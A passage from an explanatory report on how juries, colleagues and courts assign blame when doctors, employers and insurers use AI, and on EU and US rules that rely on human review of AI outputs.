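| It flagged the abnormality, and 50% of its flags are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

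Jurors judged the radiologist about the same when the AI had made the same mistake as when he had no AI. They judged him more harshly when he had rejected a correct flag from the AI. Information about error rates made them more lenient, though less so in the cancer case.

Bernstein's explanation, in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), is that people think of AI as magic and sympathise more with a radiologist who contradicts it once they learn that it makes mistakes. This fits the result when jurors were told that half of the tool's flags were wrong. It fits less well when they were told that only 1% of its all-clears were wrong, because that makes the tool sound nearly perfect. Jurors may have reasoned that if such a good tool missed the bleed, the bleed must have been hard to see.

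The team's next experiment, published in Nature Health in March 2026, varied whether the radiologist read the scan before seeing the AI's result. In both versions, a 50-year-old arrives at an emergency department with signs of a stroke, and the doctors need to rule out a bleed before giving t-PA, a drug that can make bleeding worse. The AI flags the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist sees no bleed. The patient gets the drug and suffers irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist reads the scan once, after seeing the flag. In the other, he reads it first without the AI and again after seeing the flag.

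Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a study of 282 participants in two groups. Nearly 75% found against the radiologist when the radiologist had read the scan once, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it twice. The preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, gives the counts as 106 of 142 and 74 of 140. With groups of that size, the true difference between them is probably between about 11 and 33 percentage points.

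Jurors blamed a radiologist less for missing a bleed that the AI had flagged if he had read the scan twice, before and after seeing the flag, rather than once, after seeing it. They may have given him credit for the extra effort, or for forming his own view before he saw the AI's result. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it changed both the number of readings and their order. A third group, whose radiologist read the scan twice after seeing the flag, would help show which is right. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) notes that nobody knows whether two readings would protect a radiologist when the AI also misses the abnormality.

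### Advice that departs from standard care

Some legal scholars predicted that malpractice law would discourage doctors from following unusual advice from AI, because the law favours standard care. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested this with 2,000 US adults and analysed the responses of 1,356. In their scenarios, a doctor treats a woman with ovarian cancer, and the hospital's AI recommends either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or one five times as high. The doctor accepts or rejects the advice, and the treatment harms the patient in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

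Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 with 1,202 US and 1,358 German adults (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). The table arranges both sets of results by the dose the patient received.

| Dose given | AI's recommendation | US, 2020 | US, 2023 | Germany, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 |
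| Standard | Unusual | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 |
| Unusual | Unusual | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 |
| Unusual | Standard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 |

In a 2020 study, a doctor who gave the dose that the AI recommended scored about 1.2 points higher than one who gave the same dose against its advice. Giving the standard dose raised the score by about 0.7 points. These participants therefore cared more about whether the doctor followed the AI than whether the doctor followed ordinary practice.

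Tacconelli and colleagues describe their US result as a replication, and the order of the four ratings is the same. But in 2023 doctors who agreed with the AI were rated only 0.4 points more favorably than those who disagreed, about a third of the earlier difference. Among the German public, the difference was 0.3 points for the standard dose and almost nothing for the unusual one. Neither experiment included a doctor without AI, so they can't show whether agreement protects a doctor or disagreement harms her, though the radiology results suggest the latter.

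German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, so Tacconelli and colleagues also asked 248 physicians at four German university hospitals to rate the doctors. These physicians were more lenient than the public. They gave about 6 out of 7 to a doctor who accepted the AI's advice, whichever dose it recommended, and 5.3 to a doctor who rejected advice to give the standard dose. Court experts usually have more forensic experience than these physicians, so their views may differ.

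### Whether the penalty makes doctors defer

According to Penn State's account, Baird argues that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, and that patients face anxiety and follow-up tests as a result. The inference is plausible, but the size of the incentive depends on more than the jurors' answers.

Every vignette begins after the harm has occurred, but a doctor's legal risk also depends on how likely her decision is to cause harm, as Tobia and colleagues point out. Suppose that jurors side against her in 73% of cases if she wrongly rejected the AI's advice and in 50% if she wrongly followed it, as with the brain bleed. Suppose also that she expects following the advice to harm ten of 100 such patients and rejecting it to harm five. If every harmed patient sues, she would lose five cases by following the advice and fewer than four by rejecting it. At these rates, rejecting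 the advice is legally safer whenever it reduces the chance of harm by more than about a third. The penalty for rejecting advice should therefore sway her mainly when she is unsure. In Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests*, Stremitzer similarly advises doctors to reject a recommendation they strongly believe is wrong, because doing so could prevent harm.

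Radiologists are more likely to order extra tests than to simply defer to the AI. A radiologist who sees nothing on a flagged scan can order another, and a patient is much less likely to sue over a needless scan than over a missed bleed. But a false flag could also harm a stroke patient who has no bleed, by delaying t-PA that the patient may need quickly. None of these experiments included a patient who missed treatment this way. If jurors would blame the radiologist for that too, radiologists would have less incentive to agree with the AI.

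Mock jurors also have an easier task than real ones, because they read a summary, hear no experts or lawyers, and do not deliberate. Expert testimony might shrink the effect of the AI's flag, but deliberation could enlarge it. If 12 jurors simply went with the majority, and each had a 73% chance of favouring the patient, about 92% of juries would have a majority for the patient. If each juror's chance were 56%, then 56% of juries would. The 17-point gap between individual jurors would become a 36-point gap between juries.

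Most malpractice cases settle before reaching a jury, although lawyers settle with a likely verdict in mind. Researchers have little real litigation to compare with the experiments. An executive at a malpractice insurer says in Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) that no documented US malpractice case had yet centred on AI.

The closest test of how radiologists respond is a small study by Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*. Radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions and decided who needed a follow-up scan. The supposed AI results were deliberately wrong for 12 patients, including eight healthy ones labelled abnormal. The five radiologists in the analysis recommended follow-up for 51.4% of those eight without AI, 80.5% when they believed the hospital would delete the AI's result,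 and 86.0% when they believed it would stay in the patient's file.

The rise from 80.5% to 86.0% is what one would expect if doctors avoid leaving a record of disagreement. But it amounts to about two of 40 readings, and most of the harm occurred even when there would be no record. The radiologists deferred mainly because the advice persuaded them. They knew that nobody could sue them, so real legal stakes might have a larger effect.

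### What surgeons expect

Doctors can respond only to blame they foresee, so their expectations matter. The law professor Sara Gerke and her team held focus groups with 18 surgeons from the United States and the European Union. Medical Economics reports that the surgeons generally accepted that they remain ultimately responsible when they use AI. They did not regard AI as part of the current standard of care, but many expected it to become so. Most doubted that manufacturers would bear much liability without a clear defect, and some wanted accountability to be shared when a surgeon had properly followed an AI's instructions.

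*Comparative analysis of perceptions on artificial intelligence in surgery* reports a survey of surgeons and medical students in Ireland. Among surgical trainees, 71.1% had moderate to extreme concern about liability, while 64.3% of consultants had slight concern or none. Most people in each group thought that several parties should share responsibility for complications. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European survey in which radiologists were more divided. In that survey, 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for a bad outcome from an AI system, and another 41% favoured sharing responsibility with the manufacturer.

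The surgeons' acceptance of responsibility doesn't show that they deserve all of it. A person in a moral crumple zone may also feel responsible, particularly after years of being trained to.

### Patients who want to know

The surgeons also thought that patients should know when AI is used, especially if following or rejecting its advice could change the outcome. Patients seem to agree. In a 2024 research letter in JAMA Network Open, Jodyn Platt and colleagues reported that most of the US adults they surveyed wanted to be notified when AI is used in their care.

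Patients may think less of a doctor who says they use AI. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025), in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, showed 1,276 US adults an advertisement for a family doctor. Some versions said the doctor used AI for diagnosis, treatment or administration, and the control did not mention AI. On a five-point scale, willingness to make an appointment averaged 3.61 for the control, 3.32 for administrative AI, and about 3.15 for AI in diagnosis or treatment. Participants also rated doctors who used AI as less competent, trustworthy and empathic.

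These effects are fairly small, and an advertisement is an unusual place to learn about a doctor's software. Readers may wonder why the doctor is promoting it. Patients may react differently if they hear during a consultation what the tool does and how the doctor checks it. Reis and colleagues recommend that doctors explain why they use AI and how it benefits the patient.

A doctor could avoid the penalty by not telling patients about the tool, and Gerke says in Medical Economics that US consent rules do not necessarily require disclosure in most cases. But a practice that keeps patients' trust only because they don't know about it is hard to justify to them. Gerke proposes that the duty to tell patients should grow with the tool's role, so software that tidies up notes would need less explanation than software that recommends against a biopsy.

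### Colleagues and managers

Colleagues can judge a physician's use of AI more harshly than patients do. In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025), 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins read about a physician treating a patient with diabetes. They rated his clinical skill at 5.93 out of 7 when he used no AI, 4.99 when he used generative AI to verify his decision, and 3.79 when it was his main tool for deciding. Yet the same clinicians rated generative AI as useful for accurate assessments. They volunteered from a mailing list of about 4,000, so people with strong opinions may be overrepresented.

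The penalty exists outside medicine too. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 participants. People who used AI at work expected others to see them as less competent and less motivated, and others did judge them that way. The team's poster, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024), adds that evaluators who did not use AI themselves hired AI users at a lower rate in a hiring task.

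In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) had reviewers assess identical computer code. Reviewers who believed that an engineer had used AI rated the engineer's competence 9% lower on average, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers. Some of the penalty may be a reasonable inference, since work done mostly by software is weaker evidence of the worker's own ability, but that doesn't explain why the penalty should depend on who the worker is.

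The Fuqua School of Business' *Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?* warns that the penalty also gives people a reason to hide their use of AI. A recruiter who conceals that software ranked her applicants can't give them an honest explanation, and her employer can't check whether the ranking was biased. *Inspired or entitled?* suggests that people will infer less about a worker from AI use as it becomes standard practice, which might weaken the penalty.

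Managers, by contrast, can be blamed less when an algorithm is involved. In a 2022 paper, Yochanan Bigman and colleagues reported eight studies of reactions to sex discrimination in hiring. People were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, and less inclined to hold the company responsible, mainly because they did not think an algorithm could have a prejudiced motive. An executive who buys a biased tool may therefore be blamed less than one whose recruiters are biased, even if the same number of women miss out on jobs.

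People's judgements probably also depend on the kind of task. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* reports that people criticise the use of AI for social tasks more than for technical ones such as scheduling. A manager might face more criticism for having AI write an employee's appraisal than for having it draw up the rota, although an unfair rota can do as much damage.

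### Blame and blameworthiness

These studies measure how much people blame someone, which may be more or less than that person deserves, given what she knew and could control.

Suppose the tool in the brain-bleed experiment checks 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have a bleed. It flags 41 of those 50, along with 41 patients who have no bleed, and clears the other 918, nine of whom have one. Half of its flags and 1% of its all-clears are wrong, which matches what the jurors read. A flag still raises a patient's chance of having a bleed from 5% to 50%, so a radiologist who gets that warning has a strong reason to look again before anyone gives t-PA. But jurors who learned that half the flags were wrong blamed him no more than a radiologist who had no warning.

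The jurors probably took "wrong half the time" to mean that the tool was useless. The patient's lawyer could describe the same tool as right on 95% of scans, since it makes 50 errors in 1,000, and the jurors might then blame the radiologist more for the same conduct.

Hindsight also distorts blame. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that jurors who have been shown an abnormality and can see it for themselves are hard to convince that a trained radiologist should be excused for missing it. An AI flag shown in court may have the same effect, because jurors know that the flag was right, while the radiologist had to tell it apart from the false ones.

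Other differences in how jurors assign blame are easier to defend because they reflect how careful the radiologist was. A radiologist who ignores a reliable warning acts worse than one who never received a warning, and one who reads the scan before seeing the AI's answer has taken a real precaution.

People who set rules need to know both whom jurors blame and who deserves blame. If they adopted jurors' reactions, they would penalise doctors for disagreeing with AI even when the doctors had good grounds, and would let executives off lightly for buying biased tools. But ignoring those reactions would not stop doctors from considering the blame they expect when they make decisions. A court could bring jurors' judgements closer to what is deserved by giving them the full counts, including how many of the AI's flags and all-clears were right, instead of whichever percentage suits one side.

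A hospital faces a similar choice about whether to have radiologists read each scan both before and after they see the AI's output. The first reading records what the radiologist saw before the AI could influence her, and the mock-jury result suggests that this double reading may protect her if she is sued. But Bernstein says in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that double reading takes more time, and the forcing designs that Buçinca and colleagues tested did not improve accuracy overall. The hospital still has to find out from its own scans whether double reading protects patients.

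## What the law demands of users, employers and vendors

Hospitals and employers also need to know what courts and regulators will require of them. Liability rules determine who pays after harm has occurred. Other rules apply earlier and govern how vendors and users design, check and disclose their tools. Many of these rely on a person reviewing the tool's output, so they protect people only if such reviews work.

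### Negligence when a doctor follows or rejects advice

In English law, a doctor is negligent if she falls below the standard of a reasonably competent doctor and this causes harm. In *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, Berz (2026) explains how two cases define that standard. In *Bolam* (1957), a patient suffered severe injuries during electroconvulsive therapy given without relaxant drugs or restraint. Practice varied at the time, and the court held that a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what she did as proper. In *Bolitho* (1997), the House of Lords added that this opinion must have a logical basis, so doctors cannot defend a practice that lacks one by showing that many of them follow it.

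Suppose a radiologist clears a scan that the software flagged, and the patient turns out to have a tumour. Under English law, the radiologist is not negligent if responsible radiologists would have cleared the same scan for reasons that withstand scrutiny. The same standard applies if she follows the software's advice and it proves wrong. Judges in England normally decide these cases without a jury, so the reactions of mock jurors matter less there than in the United States.

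### Whether a better tool creates a duty to use it

Michael Froomkin, Ian Kerr and Joelle Pineau predicted in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019) that malpractice law would require doctors to use diagnostic software once it was demonstrably better than they were. They feared that doctors would come under pressure to leave diagnosis to machines, and that later systems would then learn from diagnoses no human had made, so they wanted the law to keep doctors meaningfully involved.

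*Bolitho* lets a court reject a practice that better technology has made indefensible, which gives the prediction some support. In *Marriott* (1999), the Court of Appeal upheld a finding against a general practitioner who had not sent a man with a head injury back to hospital, although an expert had defended the decision. The risk was small, but the possible harm was grave and hospital tests were available.

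Berz denies that better statistics are enough to create such a duty. A tool that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform a particular doctor, and may work badly for some types of patients even if it works well overall. She adds that doctors can rely on a drug's approval without knowing the details of its trials because the standards of safety and efficacy are clear, but the standards for validating AI are less developed.

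A patient who sues because his doctor did not use a tool also has to show that the tool would more likely than not have helped. Suppose the tool finds 90 of every 100 tumours and doctors working alone find 80. If the tool's misses are unrelated to the doctors', the tool had a 90% chance of finding the tumour this doctor missed. But if the tool misses only tumours that doctors also miss, it would find ten of the 20 they overlook. The claim then fails, because the chance is 50% and the patient has to show that it was higher.

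Berz's point about individual skill has limits. A doctor who thinks she is better than the tool needs a record of results to prove it, and the managers who overrode a hiring test presumably trusted their own judgement too. Clinical guidelines also rest on averages, yet English courts expect a doctor who departs from one to explain why. Berz accepts that a duty to use a tool can arise if regulators have approved it, a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) has endorsed it, and doctors have enough information to judge it. Froomkin's team also allows that some tools may become compulsory, but Berz wants medical institutions to decide when.

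She divides the necessary information into two stages. In the first, which she calls pre-deployment transparency, doctors should know what a tool is for, where its data came from and where it performs poorly before their hospital adopts it. If these conditions hold, a doctor who still doesn't use the tool has to give a reason beyond unease, such as a patient's refusal or evidence that the tool is biased.

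The second stage is post-deployment interpretability, which means that a doctor should be able to understand in clinical terms why the tool made a particular recommendation, for example by seeing which features influenced it most. Berz argues that doctors can hardly have a duty to follow advice they cannot question.

This second requirement is open to challenge. In the melanoma experiment with members of the public, every kind of explanation reduced people's accuracy further when the AI was wrong. Berz acknowledges that such displays can overwhelm doctors. The requirement can also harm patients when a tool has been shown to work in large trials but cannot explain its output, because a doctor could ignore it without good reason and probably face no liability. The requirement is easier to defend as a way of making doctors answerable to patients than as a way of preventing mistakes.

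### Following the tool, and keeping records

Berz also considers a doctor who stops investigating because a tool did not flag a brain tumour. If NICE has endorsed the tool, her reliance on it is reasonable at first sight. It is harder to defend if she used the tool outside its intended scope, if the tool had not been validated for patients like hers, or if other evidence pointed to a tumour. When the consequences could be grave and she cannot tell why the tool gave its answer, she may have to order conventional tests as well.

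Berz argues that if a hospital knows a tool is less reliable for a particular group, its doctors may have to warn patients in that group, as they would about any other significant risk.

Missing records can count against the hospital. In *Keefe*, a shipping company had not taken compulsory noise measurements, so the court viewed the suing worker's evidence more favourably. Berz thinks courts could treat missing AI records the same way, especially where the law required the hospital to keep them. The records should show what the tool recommended and how the doctor weighed it. A sentence written at the time would also help a careful doctor, who may otherwise have to reconstruct her reasons years later.

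### When the patient can sue the vendor

In the United States, drug and device manufacturers can often rely on the learned-intermediary doctrine. If a manufacturer has adequately warned the doctor about a product's risks, the patient cannot sue the manufacturer for failing to warn them directly. The doctor is the intermediary, who knows the patient and passes the warning on.

*Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* (Etkin and Joralemon, 2026) distinguishes software that suggests a dose to a doctor from a chatbot that advises a patient directly. The learned intermediary doctrine may protect the developer in the first case, but the reason for that protection disappears when no doctor stands between the chatbot and the patient. In one study, researchers asked ChatGPT whether patients could safely take the antiviral Paxlovid with verapamil, a heart drug. It reported no interaction,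 although the combination can cause dangerously low blood pressure.

Doctors may also acquire a duty to ask patients about their use of chatbots. Etkin and Joralemon argue that as patients increasingly consult chatbots, a doctor who never asks may fall below the standard of care. US hospitals already have to ask what medicines a patient takes, but his answer would leave out a drug he stopped taking on a chatbot's advice.

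Even when a doctor is involved, the doctrine fits opaque software badly because it assumes that she can judge the product's risks better than the patient can. *From "assistant" to "autonomous"* points out that when a language model generates convincing but false evidence, the doctor is in a worse position than the developer to notice. A warning that "outputs may contain errors" does little to help her identify which outputs to doubt.

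A patient can make other claims against a vendor, such as defective design. The Harvard law professor Glenn Cohen, quoted by Medical Brief, says that patients may struggle to find out how a product works, propose a reasonable alternative design, and prove that the AI caused the harm. In May 2025, a US federal court allowed a design-defect claim against the company behind Character.AI to go ahead, and the parties settled in January 2026. Character.AI is a chatbot for the public, so the case offers little guidance on software that advises a professional.

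The European Union's new Product Liability Directive will make it easier for people harmed by defective software to claim compensation from its maker. It expressly treats software as a product and covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect if the maker refuses. The court may also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

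The directive also keeps the vendor's liability to the patient the same when a defective tool and a careless doctor together cause an injury, although national law may let the vendor recover part of the money from the doctor or hospital. This limits what the vendor can gain by blaming the doctor and could reduce the tendency to place everyone's liability on the doctor.

A patient whose disease the tool missed still has to show that the tool was less safe than people were entitled to expect, because a wrong answer alone does not prove a defect. Software already on the market stays under the 1985 rules, which do not mention software. *Beyond Automation* notes that much will depend on how each country implements the directive, and that courts must assess a defective product, a failing organisation and a negligent professional separately.

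The directive does little for the rejected job applicant. It covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not a lost job opportunity or discrimination alone. She has to rely on employment and data protection law.

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have helped people bring fault-based claims, but withdrew it. *AI liability*, in Becker's Hospital Review, cites a November 2025 survey by the World Health Organization's European office in which only four countries reported having liability standards for AI errors in healthcare.

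### Proposals for dividing liability

US doctors are trying to change who pays for harm caused by clinical AI. Muoio (2026), in *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*, reports that the American Medical Association published a framework in October 2026 on who should bear responsibility for clinical AI. According to Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, it divides liability among physicians, developers and health systems, and targets vendors' indemnification clauses, which typically require the customer to cover the vendor's costs if someone sues. A hospital that signs one may have to pay for a fault in software it could not inspect.

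In November, Bettelheim (2026) reported in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* that doctors were seeking protection from liability for AI errors. Protection makes sense for a doctor who used an approved tool as instructed and had no reason to doubt it. But unless the vendor or the hospital takes over the liability, the injured patient will bear the cost.

A proposal in *Nature* in July 2026 would assign liability according to how large a role AI plays in care. Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025), in *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*, similarly expect a person's share of responsibility to grow with her involvement in the decision. The idea works well at the extremes. A radiologist who uses software to measure a lesion still makes the diagnosis herself, while the maker of an autonomous eye test has replaced the specialist.

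Most disputes would fall between these, and the parties would argue about how large the tool's role was. A court would have to look at the reviewer's caseload, what the screen shows and the reviewer's actual power to depart from the tool, because vendors would call every product assistive if the label decided the matter. The size of a tool's role is also a separate question from who is at fault. A program that only converts a patient's weight from pounds to kilograms plays a tiny part in his care, but if a wrong conversion leads to him receiving twice the right dose, the developer should bear most of the liability.

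### European rules on human review

The table lists the main rules that depend on a human reviewer, with their status in late November 2026.

| Rule | Decisions covered | What the reviewer must do or have | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law, Article 22 | Solely automated, with significant effects | Intervene when the person asks | In force since 2018 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Made with "high-risk" systems | Competence, training, authority and support | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
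| California SB 1120 | Health insurers' decisions on medical necessity | Hold a licence and decide the case | In force since January 2025 |
| California privacy rules | Significant decisions without real human involvement | Understand and analyse the output, and be able to change the decision | Apply from 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Consequential decisions that a tool materially influenced | Training, power to override, no deference | Applies from 1 January 2027, enforcement on hold |
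| California SB 947 | Discipline and dismissal | Corroborate the output | Applies from 1 July 2027 |

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes recruitment software, credit-scoring software and many medical devices as high-risk systems. Article 14 requires vendors to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

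Awareness of AI's risks offers modest protection. Physicians with 20 hours of training in AI still did much worse when ChatGPT's advice contained errors. Giorgetti and colleagues note that Article 14 gives little detail on how people should oversee AI. They imagine a clinic that adopts an accurate tool, reduces its doctors to "controllers" and gives each of them more patients. These doctors have too little time to judge the tool's output, so their oversight mainly ensures that someone can be blamed for its errors.

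Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the tool to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, and to tell workers before using a high-risk system on them. The imaginary clinic would have trouble showing that its doctors had the necessary support. But the Act sets no minimum time for a review, so a regulator would have to use the logs to argue that the doctors lacked support.

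Article 86 gives some people a right to an explanation. If an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk system's output, and the decision significantly affects someone in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. An answer such as "The system gave her a 62" would not be enough. The right covers only the uses listed in one annex of the Act. These include recruitment and credit but not most diagnostic devices, so a woman whose radiologist misread her mammogram while using AI usually cannot demand an explanation under Article 86.

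The applicant cannot yet rely on these protections. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed duties but depends on the same classification of systems as high-risk, so whether it applies in the meantime is open to argument.

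### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The article makes exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws. When the exception is based on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give her side and contest the decision.

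A company might try to avoid a rule about "solely" automated decisions by having an employee sign each one. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made that harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated a score for a woman's ability to repay, and a lender refused her a loan. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it would not disclose the weights and said that the lender had made the decision.

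The court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, there would be a gap in the applicant's legal protection, because the bank did not know how the score worked and the agency would not have decided anything.

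Under this test, the influence of the output matters more than who formally signs the decision. The test could also apply to recruitment software. If an employer rejects 98 of every 100 applicants who score below 40, the vendor that produces the score may be making decisions under Article 22, whatever its contract says. The vendor's position is less clear if the employer rejects 70 of the 100, because the court did not say how strong the influence has to be. A high rejection rate may also result from careful review of weak applicants, so a court would need to see how the employer reached its decisions.

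In a 2025 case about a woman refused a mobile phone contract of €10 a month, the same court decided what such an explanation must contain. The company has to describe, in terms she can understand, how it used her data to reach the result, and a formula alone is not enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it has to give the information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against her right to an explanation.

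### US rules for clinical software and health insurers

A 2016 US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. The software must support a health professional and let her independently review the basis for its recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on it. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify for the exemption, so the mammogram tool is still regulated as a medical device.

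The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. It no longer intends to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise qualifies for the exemption. Etkin and Joralemon observe that the guidance assumes AI is used within supervised clinical practice. The exemption depends on whether a doctor can check the software's reasoning, but the FDA does not require proof that she does. This is a weakness because doctors may be least likely to question a recommendation that comes without alternatives.

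California regulates insurers more directly. SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars them from letting AI deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or other qualified professional must make that decision and must consider the patient's history and individual circumstances. The insurer may not base a decision only on data about groups of patients.

Spending 1.2 seconds on each claim, as Cigna allegedly did, would be hard to reconcile with that duty, although SB 1120 sets no minimum time. The law would not have helped the UnitedHealth plaintiffs much, because federal law governs coverage decisions in Medicare Advantage. California has since extended the principle to treatment with AB 1979, which bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*.

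### Dismissals in California

On 30 September 2026, California's governor signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act. From 1 July 2027, it bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* explains that if an employer "primarily" relies on such a system, a person must corroborate the decision. If that person can't corroborate it, or finds the system's output inaccurate or misleading, the employer may not use the output. The employer must also tell the worker that it primarily relied on the system.

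The law does not define "primarily", so an employer who wants to avoid the duties can say that the software was one consideration among several. The wording also seems to let the reviewer corroborate an output with the same data that produced it. Suppose software reports that a warehouse worker was idle for two hours, when in fact his scanner had stopped sending data. A reviewer who opens the scanner log will find the same gap. She would discover the fault only if she asked the worker or his supervisor, and the law mentions such evidence as an option.

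The law does not cover hiring. *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* notes that the governor vetoed a broader bill in 2025 that would have covered it. Applicants may get some protection from California's privacy rules, which apply from 1 January 2027 to businesses above certain sizes. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that the rules cover only tools that substantially replace human decisions. A business falls outside them if its reviewer knows how to interpret the tool's output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and can change the decision.

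### Colorado's narrower law

Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI in 2024 and repealed it before it took effect. Its replacement, SB 26-189, applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 in areas such as employment, lending, insurance and healthcare. The new law drops the old requirements to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and to complete a yearly impact assessment, as Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) explains. It focuses instead on what affected people are told and what they can do about a decision.

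An organisation must give notice that it uses a covered tool. If the result is bad for the person, the organisation has 30 days to explain the decision and the tool's role. The person can then ask to correct wrong personal data and, where commercially reasonable, to have a human reconsider the decision. The reviewer must have training and the power to override the decision, and must not defer to the tool's output.

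The applicant who spent two years nursing a parent cannot correct her score, because the law excludes scores and predictions from correction. She can't correct the gap in her work history either, because the record is accurate. Her best hope is the human review, where someone could finally read her covering letter.

Unlike California's privacy rules, the Colorado law still applies when a person makes the final decision, as long as the tool's output was more than a trivial factor in it. In discrimination suits under existing state law, courts will divide responsibility between developer and user according to each one's fault, and a contract cannot make one party pay for the other's discriminatory use of the tool.

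Enforcement is uncertain. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, with fines of up to $20,000 per violation, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026). But the AI company xAI sued over the old law in April 2026, and the parties agreed to delay enforcement of both that law and its replacement. The attorney general cannot act on any violation until 14 days after the court rules on a request that xAI has not yet made. xAI has 28 days after the final rules are adopted to make it. If the rules are adopted on the deadline of 1 January, xAI will have until 29 January, so employers may face no state penalty for what they do in the first weeks of the year.

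EPIC, a privacy group, complains in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that the law exempts many industries and that individuals cannot sue over violations. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asks for at least 12 months between the final rules and the first obligations. The attorney general has promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations", but the Chamber points out that this promise does not bind later decisions.

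### Whether a human reviewer protects people

All these rules on review assume that a person can protect others from a tool's mistakes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight required of them. He also thought the policies could make matters worse, because a faulty tool looks safer when a person oversees it, and the agency that chose it can blame that person when the tool fails.

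Green proposed that an agency should first justify using the tool at all and show evidence that people can oversee it as the agency plans. The public would then be able to review the plan and reject it. This puts the burden on the institution instead of the person overseeing the tool.

The experiments support much of his first claim, with an important exception. People often went along with a biased hiring tool, but those checking greenhouse gas figures caught most of the wrong digits. Review seems to work better when the reviewer can see the mistake by comparing two things directly. Laws that set the same human review requirement for hiring scores and misread prescriptions don't account for this difference.

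Green's second claim applies most clearly where having a reviewer exempts the organisation from other duties. If a California lender can avoid letting applicants opt out of its software by paying a reviewer to look at each score, it has a reason to do so even if the reviewer corrects nothing. The three-part test requires the reviewer to analyse the output, but a lender's training manual can describe an analysis that nobody has time to perform. The SCHUFA approach is harder to evade because a court can look at what happened to people with low scores.

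The best reply to Green is that catching errors is only one of the reviewer's jobs. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price distinguish several roles for a person in an automated process, including correcting mistakes, giving reasons, taking responsibility, and showing respect for the affected person by hearing them out. They argue that lawmakers should decide which role they want the person to play and then provide what that role requires. For example, a recruiter who catches few scoring errors can still read an applicant's letter and explain a rejection.

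Review on request also differs from the routine checking studied in most experiments, because the reviewer has one case instead of 300 and can use the complaint to decide where to look. US insurers reversed nearly all the denials of nursing-home admission that were appealed, but most denials were never reviewed. A right to review therefore mainly protects people who know about it and have the energy to use it.

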